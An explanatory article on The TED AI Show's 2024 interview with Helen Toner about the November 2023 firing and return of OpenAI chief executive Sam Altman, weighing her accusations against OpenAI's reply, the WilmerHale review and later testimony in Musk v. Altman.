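# The TED AI Show in 2024 and Helen Toner's Account of the OpenAI Board Crisis

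## The podcast, and the OpenAI crisis of November 2023

The TED AI Show is a podcast about artificial intelligence that TED, the nonprofit known for its conferences of short talks, launched on 21 May 2024. Bilawal Sidhu, a former Google product manager, hosted it. The second episode, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), came out on 28 May and was a 40-minute interview with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2023, Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job within five days. On the show, Toner explained the decision at length in public for the first time, accusing Altman of misleading the board for years.

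### The show

TED (2024) released a one-minute trailer for the podcast on 16 April, inviting listeners who were "optimistic, pessimistic, or somewhere in between" about AI. In its description of the show, TED said that some predictions about AI "are just hype", but that others suggest "everything we know is about to fundamentally change". Sidhu's job was to work with researchers, artists, journalists and AI developers to help a general audience tell the two apart.

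Before hosting the show, Sidhu spent six years at Google, where he helped build virtual-reality cameras and worked on Immersive View, a 3D mode of Google Maps, according to *Blending reality & imagination using art + science*, a podcast page from the visual-effects trade site fxguide. By the time the show began, he was also investing his own money in very young companies as an angel investor and working as a scout for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His interests there included generative AI, so he had a stake in the commercial success of the technology he was asking about. Even so, in his introduction to the Toner interview, he argued that companies cannot always govern themselves well and that outside regulation is needed for balance.

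TED made the show with the production company Cosmic Standard as part of the TED Audio Collective, its group of podcasts. Ivana Tucker was the showrunner and Eliza Smith the executive producer. The credits of the Toner episode also list two fact-checkers.

In most episodes, Sidhu opens with a scripted introduction, interviews a guest, breaks in now and then to explain something a newcomer would miss, and ends with his own view of what he has heard. In Toner's episode, he used the introduction to retell the firing and the closing to read a statement from the chair of OpenAI's new board. Of the 25 original episodes, 21 have one guest and three have two. In the remaining one, from November 2024, Sidhu tries ChatGPT's voice mode and discusses it with his producer. People from technology companies, including Meta, Nvidia and GitHub, appear in 12 of the 25. Academics, journalists and campaigners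 account for most of the others.

TED also used the show's feed to promote other podcasts, so not every entry is an episode of the show. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show*, a dated list of everything in the feed, has 33 entries for 2024: the trailer, 24 original episodes and eight entries from other podcasts. Play Podcasts, a second directory, also lists 33 for that year. One more original episode followed in January 2025, bringing the total to 25, the number Sidhu gave when he signed off.

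The borrowed episodes mostly filled a summer break. TED also put the first episode, *Is AI destroying our sense of reality?*, on the feed of its older podcast TED Tech, and promised more every Tuesday. The show's own feed had an episode every Tuesday from 21 May to 17 December, though for six weeks in July and August these came from another podcast. In one extra episode, on Thursday 19 September, the political scientist Ian Bremmer discussed a United Nations report on governing AI.

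The run ended on 21 January 2025 with an episode on digital maps, *How Pokemon Go and augmented reality are transforming how we'll navigate* (2025). In its last minutes, Sidhu called it the end of "season one" and said he was becoming a guest curator who would bring technology speakers to TED's stage. He told listeners he would be back "not as the host of the show, but as the guest". TED had advertised the episode as teasing "a big update about season 2".

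No second season has appeared in the feed. My Podcast Data lists only three later entries, all from other podcasts. Two are from April 2025, and one, from TED Tech, is dated 10 July 2026. Sidhu stayed with TED in his new role. AWE, a conference on augmented and virtual reality, billed him in 2026 as TED's technology curator.

### Who controlled OpenAI

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation with the stated aim of developing AI for the good of humanity. Building large AI models turned out to cost far more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI added a business that could take investors' money. The founders did not want investors to take control, so they settled on an unusual structure.

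The original charity, OpenAI, Inc., was at the top of OpenAI's corporate structure. It owned a company that controlled OpenAI Global, LLC, the business that came to sell ChatGPT. Employees and outside investors held their stakes through a separate holding company. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest about $10 billion in cash and computing credits, owned a minority share of OpenAI Global. That business was "capped-profit", meaning investors could earn only up to a set multiple of their investment.

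The directors of the nonprofit, not the holders of those shares, decided who ran OpenAI, and their duty was to the charity's mission. Toner said on The TED AI Show that the board existed to make sure that the mission came "first over profits, investor interests, and other things". Unlike the board of an ordinary company, OpenAI's board could, at least on paper, dismiss a successful chief executive without answering to shareholders, although investors valued the business at about $80 billion in October 2023.

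The board was also small. Three directors had left during 2023: the venture capitalists Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Six remained:

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Voted to fire Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chairman of the board | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes |
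| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | Yes |

The departures had reduced the board from nine members to six, so four votes were now a majority. The three directors from outside the company still needed one insider, and Sutskever, a co-founder, joined them. OpenAI's bylaws, which dated from January 2016, let a majority remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

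Toner was the policy specialist among the six. Born in Melbourne in 1992, she earned a degree in chemical engineering there and came across effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. She then worked for GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, where she studied AI policy, including its military and geopolitical side. In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, learning Chinese and researching AI and defence for an Oxford University centre.

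In January 2019 she became director of strategy at the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that advises policymakers on technologies such as AI. She took a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown while working there, and has since become the centre's interim executive director. She joined OpenAI's board in late 2021, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, asked her to replace him. Open Philanthropy had also provided CSET's founding grant of $55 million over five years. Toner was therefore an outsider to the company, but she came from a fairly close-knit circle of people who had thought about the risks of advanced AI for years.

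### Five days in November

There were few public signs of a crisis. Earlier in November 2023, Altman had presented a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, at OpenAI's first developer conference and then appeared at a summit of Pacific nations in San Francisco. The four directors had been privately discussing his future for weeks. Toner recalled on The TED AI Show that they told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers.

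Around noon Pacific time on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that it was dismissing him, effective a few minutes later. Sutskever told Brockman on a second call. Within the hour, the board announced the decision publicly. It wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, and that it no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI. The board gave no examples, and employees, investors and reporters spent the weekend guessing at the reasons.

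Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, as did research director Jakub Pachocki and two other senior researchers. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. Microsoft had received almost no notice, and its share price fell.

By Saturday investors, reportedly including Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital, were working to bring Altman back. Thrive had been about to lead a sale of OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt, which also mattered to employees, who could use such sales to turn their shares into cash. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but a deadline passed without a deal.

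Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati and other senior managers wanted Altman back and a new board. Altman's side also wanted the directors to clear him of wrongdoing. The talks failed. The board had been looking for someone else to run the company, but two technology executives had reportedly turned down the job. Dario Amodei, the head of the rival AI company Anthropic, had also declined to discuss a deal that might have led to a merger. That night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

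Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, joined by Pachocki and the two other researchers who had resigned. Employees still at OpenAI could now follow Altman to a company with the money and computers to continue their work. On Monday 20 November they published a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it.

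Sutskever, one of the signatories, had voted for the firing on Friday, but by Monday he was publicly apologising for his part in it. The board had lost its only ally among the company's leaders. It still had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but that power would be worthless if the staff walked out, and nearly all of them had said they would.

The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman was chief executive again by the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman also made concessions, accepting an investigation into his conduct and a board without him or Brockman. The law firm WilmerHale finished the investigation in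 March 2024, and Altman then rejoined the board along with three new directors.

### Toner's silence

Between the firing and the podcast, Toner said very little in public about why she had voted as she did. Sidhu told his listeners that an internal investigation was still under way when she left the board and that she had been "advised to keep mum". He said that news coverage and posts had given him a picture of her as a pessimist standing in the way of progress, or as someone using safety as a weapon in a bid for power.

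Sidhu changed his mind after meeting Toner in Vancouver in the spring of 2024, at the annual TED conference, where she was a speaker. She told him a short version of the story, and he asked her to tell the long one on the show. The investigation explains her caution up to March 2024. Sidhu gave no reason for the further delay until late May, which may just have been the time it took to arrange and record the interview.

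The timing gave Toner a larger audience. Sutskever and Jan Leike had left OpenAI in mid-May, shortly before Sidhu recorded his introduction. Both were leaders of the "superalignment" team, which worked on keeping future, much more capable AI systems under human control. Reporters were already asking again what had gone wrong between OpenAI's leadership and its safety researchers. TED also aired the interview a second time, as a "Sunday Pick", to introduce the new TED AI Show to listeners who had not yet found it.

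## Toner's account of the firing, and OpenAI's reply

On Sunday 26 May 2024, two days before the episode came out, Toner and McCauley argued in an essay in The Economist that governments must regulate AI companies because the companies cannot reliably regulate themselves. Kachwala (2024) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, that they stood by the firing. They also saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs. The essay was mostly about policy, while on the podcast Toner described what she believed Altman had done.

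### The accusations

Toner told The TED AI Show that Altman had for years made it very difficult for the nonprofit board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said she could not share every example, but gave four.

Toner's first example was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She said that nobody had told the directors it was coming and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Her complaint was that the people responsible for overseeing OpenAI had found out about its most important product at the same time as everyone else, not that the chatbot was dangerous.

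Her second example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman owned. Toner said he never told the board about his ownership, while "constantly" claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. A director who stands to gain from the company's profits may find it harder to put the mission first.

Toner then said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well the processes worked or what needed to change. She did not identify the processes or explain what he had got wrong.

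The last example was already well known. In October 2023, Toner had co-written a research paper for policymakers that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Altman was unhappy about it, and the timing was awkward because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner said the press had overplayed the paper and its contents had nothing to do with the firing. In her account, Altman damaged the directors' trust when he "started lying to other board members" to get her removed from the board.

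Toner did not describe the lies. A claim-by-claim critique of the interview, *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, connects the accusation to an earlier New York Times report. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, but when they asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". Toner placed the episode in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman, so by her account the quarrel over the paper strengthened an existing case against him.

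That same month, Toner said, two OpenAI executives began telling the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They said that they could not trust him and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and they used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not believe he would change or that he was the right person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. They sent screenshots and other documents that, according to Toner, showed him lying and manipulating people.

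Toner did not name either executive, but said both had since tried to play down what they told the board. The New York Times had earlier pointed to Murati and Sutskever. Murati's lawyer denied that she had approached the board to get Altman fired, and Sutskever's lawyer denied that he had approached the board at all.

Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single incident. But after years of such incidents, she said, all four directors who voted to fire him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. A board sees little of a company directly and relies mainly on the chief executive for information. If directors cannot trust that information, they cannot do their job, however well the company is doing. She added that the directors had tried to fix the problem with better structures and procedures before deciding to replace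 him.

Toner's argument rests on a pattern of incidents, so no single one has to be serious enough to justify dismissal. This also makes the argument hard for outsiders to test. They can check whether the board knew about ChatGPT, but they cannot judge the pattern because Toner would not disclose some of the examples.

### Secrecy and the staff revolt

Toner said the directors planned the firing in secret because they expected that if Altman had "any inkling" of it, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could act. The secrecy left Altman no time to stop the vote, but it also meant that the directors had not prepared anyone else for the news. In their letter threatening to leave, employees complained that the board had never provided written evidence for its allegations, despite many requests.

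Sidhu asked Toner why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. She gave three reasons. First, employees heard that either Altman would return at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. Toner said these were never the only options, and the eventual deal was neither. But she understood why so many people went along. Some were about to make a lot of money from the planned share sale, while others loved their team or did not want to lose their job.

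Her second reason was that employees feared Altman. They had seen him retaliate against critics, she said, and some had experienced it themselves. Once colleagues began calling for his return, those employees could not easily object, because he might make their lives miserable if he came back.

Toner's third reason was that the board's problem with Altman was not new. She said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, had fired him and that this was "hushed up at the time". At Loopt, the social-networking company he founded before that, managers had apparently twice asked Loopt's board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Both stories came from newspaper reports published after OpenAI fired him. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly denied the Y Combinator story within days of the podcast episode. This third reason is an odd explanation of the staff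 revolt, since few employees would have rallied to Altman because of trouble at his earlier companies. It works better as a defence of the directors against the suggestion that they simply did not get on with him.

Toner also said that the directors, like the staff, had not wanted the company to fall apart. An anonymous writer on X accused her of lying about this. According to the employees' letter, the board had told managers that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, replied that the two statements were compatible, because the directors could want the company to survive while recognizing that the charity's mission might require otherwise in the worst case. He pointed out that they had let Altman return and given up control to keep the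 company together.

### The interview and its reception

Sidhu's interview gave listeners a clear account of Toner's case but did not test it. He asked only two questions about the firing, one inviting her to tell "the long version" of the story and one about the pressure to reinstate Altman, before moving on to regulation. He did not ask what Altman had said about the safety processes, what the lies to other directors were, or whether the board had put the executives' complaints to Altman before dismissing him. When the research paper came up, he broke in to summarise it and told listeners he would not go into the details.

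Altman had little time to respond. Toner wrote on X on the day of release that she had recorded the interview "a few weeks ago", but Sidhu said in the closing segment that his team had sent Altman a transcript only "a couple of hours ago". Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's new board, replied, and Sidhu read the reply in full without comment.

The press focused on the remark about Twitter. In the Fortune article *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) called Toner a ringleader of a failed "coup" and acknowledged that readers might put her remarks down to sour grapes. He took them more seriously because other people were making similar complaints that month. Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's superalignment team, had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike joined Anthropic on the day the episode came out.

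Two other disputes made Toner's story timely. The news site Vox had revealed a clause under which departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" at the company. The actress Scarlett Johansson had also accused OpenAI of giving ChatGPT a voice like hers after she turned down Altman's request to use her own. OpenAI denied the accusation. Both disputes made it harder to dismiss Toner as a sore loser, though neither is evidence of what Altman told the directors in 2022 and 2023.

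The claim-by-claim critique was more skeptical. It argued that a journalist could find five employees at almost any large company willing to say anonymously that the chief executive was frightening or manipulative, so readers should give weight only to specific accusations backed by evidence, or to credible people speaking under their own names. Toner used her own name but produced no documents. The critique considered most of her important claims unresolved, and gave a 40% chance that personality differences explained most of the breakdown.

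### OpenAI's reply

Taylor's statement opened by saying that OpenAI was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He cited the WilmerHale review's conclusion that the firing was not prompted by concerns about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. He also pointed out that more than 95% of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Taylor did not respond to any of Toner's examples.

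He and Lawrence Summers made a fuller case in The Economist on Thursday 30 May. They wrote that the old directors, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to join the board, and that they had not forced their way on. They said their first step had been to commission an outside review, to which both women had given "ample input". On this view, Toner was reopening a settled matter, because investigators had already heard her complaints and had access to documents and witnesses that podcast listeners did not.

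Taylor and Summers also defended Altman, saying that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They added that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They agreed with their predecessors that AI needs regulation. Their praise for Altman is weak evidence about the earlier period, however, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has strong reason to be open with the next board.

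Altman gave his own answer the same day, speaking by video to a United Nations conference on AI in Geneva. His interviewer was Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, which had signed a deal with OpenAI a day earlier. When Thompson asked about Toner's comments, Altman replied, "I disagree with her recollection of events," according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*. He said Toner "genuinely cares about a good AGI outcome" and wished her well, but said he did not want to get into a "line-by-line refutation".

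He was a little more specific about ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had regarded the release as low-key and had not expected what followed. He said the company had "talked a lot with our board" about a gradual plan for releasing its models, but he did not say that anyone had told the directors about ChatGPT itself. When asked about OpenAI's governance more generally, he declined to go into detail.

### The WilmerHale review

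Both of OpenAI's written replies relied on the WilmerHale review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw as a special committee of the new board. Taylor announced in an update on 8 December (OpenAI, 2023) that they had interviewed several law firms and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin.

The lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. They looked into the management and governance problems that people had raised with the old board, and others they found themselves. In March 2024, OpenAI published a few paragraphs summarizing their findings and announced that the board had full confidence in Altman. The company also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

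Some of the findings favoured the directors who had fired Altman. WilmerHale concluded that their public announcement, which said he was "not consistently candid", had accurately stated their reasons. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", had believed that removing him would ease internal management problems, and had not expected to destabilise the company. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith".

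WilmerHale's other findings favoured Altman. It found that the directors had rushed, given important stakeholders no advance notice, and acted without a full inquiry or a chance for him to answer their concerns. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase is weaker than it may sound, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when nothing obliges it to, and WilmerHale accepted that this board had the power to do so. The summary attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" but does not explain what caused it. It contains no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors about ChatGPT, the OpenAI Startup Fund, safety processes or McCauley's wishes. Confirming that the directors gave their real reasons also does not establish that those reasons were sound.

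OpenAI published nothing beyond the summary. In their Economist essay, Toner and McCauley objected that the company had offered few specifics and had not shown the report to employees, the press or the public. In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that the investigation had never produced a written report, according to Tech Brew. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted a report, but that could have been an oral one, as OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the special committee. If the New Yorker is right, anyone who was not at those briefings has had to rely on what the lawyers, Taylor and Summers passed on.

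The claim-by-claim critique defends OpenAI on this point, arguing that companies do not usually publish internal investigations and that the summary seemed about as detailed as most. The writer also found the complaint somewhat ironic, since the old board had itself been criticised for explaining too little.

### Objections to the reply

Marcus thought that Taylor and Summers had answered an accusation nobody had made. The old board had said that Altman was not candid, and Toner's words on the podcast, such as "lying" and "withholding", were also about honesty. The board had never said that it fired him over an immediate danger from OpenAI's technology. Yet Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale's finding on safety and left out its finding that trust had broken down. Marcus noted that they never used the word "candor". He called this misdirection, though he could not say whether it was deliberate.

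He was right about the central point. WilmerHale's finding that product safety did not motivate the firing is compatible with Toner's account, and she too had rejected the theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors. But Taylor and Summers had some reason to discuss safety, because people had speculated about a safety scare since November and one of Toner's examples was about safety processes. Marcus himself connected safety with trust, since directors who cannot trust the chief executive may not find out about a dangerous product in time to stop it.

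Shivon Zilis, a former colleague of Toner's who had left the board earlier in 2023, criticised the review itself when she testified in May 2026 in Musk v. Altman. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying the charity's mission. Zilis said several things about the firing and its aftermath had troubled her, including the removal of directors who had voted against Altman. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge's live coverage that she found it "more concerning than anything else" that the firm OpenAI hired to investigate had not told the public what really happened.

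Zilis was not a neutral witness. She had worked for three of Musk's companies and has four children with him, according to Local News Matters (2026), and his lawyers called her to testify. But she also considered Altman a friend and had sent him a supportive message after the firing. Her complaint also seems misdirected, because a law firm normally needs its client's permission to publish its findings, and the client was OpenAI.

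Musk's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the review from the trial, arguing among other things that OpenAI had selectively disclosed confidential legal material. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, barred OpenAI's witnesses from testifying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which the company relied. They could say only that OpenAI had consulted lawyers. The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release that announced the results. She reasoned that letting OpenAI use the review to support its position would have required a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She did not rule on whether WilmerHale had done its work well. Jurors instead heard recorded testimony from people who had been there, including Toner and Murati.

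## The disputed points and the later evidence

In 2024, public knowledge of the firing came mainly from Toner, unnamed sources in newspapers and OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. Musk v. Altman added sworn testimony from most of the people involved. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the 2025 depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains excerpts. At the trial, jurors watched recordings of Toner, McCauley and Murati, and heard Sutskever and Altman in person.

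In May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. It therefore did not decide whether Altman had misled the directors who fired him. That question was a side issue in the case, though Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios reported in *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

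Every important witness had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats because of the decision they were defending. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues noticed that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had reasons to go easy on Altman, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Altman was a defendant in a lawsuit by Musk, who wanted tens of billions of dollars and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

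Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior" had led to the firing, rather than any single act. In her deposition, McCauley agreed that six incidents read out by a lawyer had contributed. One was the ChatGPT launch, three concerned safety reviews, one concerned Toner's place on the board, and one was Altman's slowness in adding a safety expert to the board. Words such as "misrepresentation" in that list were the lawyer's.

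### ChatGPT

Nobody disputes that Toner found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She repeated this under oath, and Altman's reply in 2024 did not contradict her. The disagreement is over whether he should have told the directors.

The underlying model was already available, and few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT's launch. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would use it, with a highest guess of 100,000. Altman could reasonably have thought the release too minor to report. The evaluation therefore judges Toner's claim true but not clearly serious, unless Altman had broken a rule or expectation the board had set.

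Neither Toner nor Zilis described such a rule in the testimony that Robertson and colleagues reported. Zilis did say that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern", and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised internally. If she is right, the directors raised the grievance while she was still on the board, months before the firing, and did not come up with it afterwards to justify the decision.

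Toner was not surprised to be left out, she testified. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She took the episode as a sign that Altman did not want to help the board oversee him. Her lack of surprise supports her claim that the problem was long-running, but it also suggests that the directors had put up with poor information for some time.

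Toner's own deposition mentions a demonstration of GPT-4 to the board in the summer of 2022, which fits Altman's statement that he had discussed release plans with the directors. His failure to mention ChatGPT after telling them about a more powerful model looks more like a misjudgment of what mattered than concealment, though it left them just as uninformed about the release.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

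OpenAI said in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to start quickly. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Toner said in her deposition that D'Angelo was at a dinner where founders and investors asked him about possible conflicts of interest between the fund and OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board and some executives to ask about it, and in the exchange that followed the directors discovered that Altman owned the fund.

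They first worried that OpenAI was putting engineering time and expertise into the fund's start-ups when the benefits might not flow back to OpenAI's investors. Toner said they turned only after that to Altman's position as a supposedly independent director who had not disclosed his role.

Altman testified at the trial that he never received any money from the fund, according to The Verge's live coverage (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He had temporarily been its general partner, the person or firm that legally runs a venture fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares. He said giving the position to anyone else would have had "adverse tax consequences". He also said he stayed out of decisions on deals between OpenAI and companies he had invested in.

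This reason is plausible, but it does not explain why the directors found out by accident. General partners usually take a share of a fund's profits, so a board would want to know who held the position, even if he never received any money. Toner called his interest a "financial stake". Whether that is accurate depends on what the fund's legal documents entitled him to, which the published excerpts of her deposition do not establish.

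Toner's claim on the podcast that Altman "constantly" denied having a financial interest is also hard to confirm. The 2024 critique found no public example. Altman had told a Senate hearing that he had no equity in OpenAI, which was true. Toner may have meant his private statements to the board, or his status as an independent director.

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) summarised the testimony as showing that the fund was the main reason for the firing. This is hard to reconcile with Toner's insistence on a pattern, and the fund was not among the six incidents McCauley confirmed.

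### Safety processes

Toner's accusation about safety processes was her vaguest in 2024, and when the critique was written, her word was the only evidence for it. Later testimony identified the process as the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review potentially risky models before release. The directors believed Altman had misinformed them about its work.

McCauley confirmed three incidents. In the first, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three improvements to GPT-4 when, by her account, it had not approved all of them. This incident is the closest of the three to Toner's original claim, because the directors themselves received the inaccurate information.

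The second involved a test of GPT-4 in India, which went ahead without the safety board's review. Altman did not tell the directors. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Toner testified that Microsoft had released a version without approval, so the complaint against Altman is about his silence rather than the release. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, also criticised the test at the trial. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the model posed no major risk but that she was worried about the precedent.

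The third concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman presented in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared the model to skip the safety board. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. McCauley said the directors saw screenshots to that effect.

The evidence here is weaker than it first appears. Sutskever had given the directors those screenshots, which he had got from Murati. He admitted in his deposition that he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he thought he knew at the time, but that his knowledge was secondhand. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her is firsthand, but it is one person's account, and a false statement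 to her is different from a false statement to the board.

Musk's lawyers asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, how a board should react if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer replied that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. He charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour and relied on facts the lawyers asked him to assume. His answer helps explain why the directors would have cared, but it is not evidence that they were right about what happened.

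### Toner's paper and the board seats

Altman and Sutskever both objected to Toner's October 2023 paper. Sutskever testified that he found it strange, and "not far from obviously inappropriate", for a director to publish an article praising Anthropic. He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave and, at least at one point, supported the idea, so Altman's wish to remove her was not just a personal grudge.

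Altman is accused of misquoting a colleague to get his way. According to Field and Lopatto, jurors heard that Altman told Sutskever another director, McCauley, had suggested Toner should resign, and that McCauley denied having said so. She confirmed under oath that Altman had misrepresented her as saying Toner should "obviously" go.

In 2024 the critique called this claim equivocal because Toner was the only person making it under her own name. It also pointed out that The Wall Street Journal's sources had described a "misleading perception", which is milder than a lie. McCauley's testimony strengthens the claim, because she knows what she said about Toner and has now denied on oath the remark attributed to her. But she cannot say exactly what Altman told Sutskever, and Sutskever did not remember the specifics when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about the conversation, so a misunderstanding remains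 possible.

In her deposition, Toner also described disputes over other board seats that she had not mentioned on the podcast. In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large. D'Angelo's company, Quora, offered chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors through a product called Poe. Toner was surprised because the board had already agreed that the disqualifying conflict was close involvement with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was confusing staff.

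By Toner's account, Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about the problem but never really tried to solve it. She inferred that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. Still, a director whose company sells access to rivals' models raises a fair question, whatever the board had agreed earlier.

The directors also argued about whom to add to the board. They considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said Altman generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead, and that his delays contributed significantly to the deadlock. She also recalled that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. Toner thought this showed contempt for the board's independence, but Altman had told the directors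 about the plan and dropped it after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

### The executives' complaints

On the podcast, Toner said that two executives had sent the directors screenshots and documents about Altman. Sutskever confirmed the substance of this in his deposition on 1 October 2025. After he discussed his concerns with the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it only to those three, in a disappearing email. On the first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought Altman should be dismissed. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

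Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but did not think it feasible until the departures of 2023, because most directors had been obviously friendly with Altman. At the trial he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters (2026). That sounds more deliberate than his deposition, in which he said "planning" was the wrong word. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, which contradicts his lawyer's denial in 2024.

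The memo strongly supports Toner's claim that senior people complained and supplied documents. It is weaker evidence against Altman, because most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever said he "fully believed" what she told him. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to other people who had seen the events, but he did not know whether anyone had done so. The directors seemed to have two sources, Sutskever and Murati, but much of what Sutskever gave them came from her. Some of it was firsthand, including his complaint that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run.

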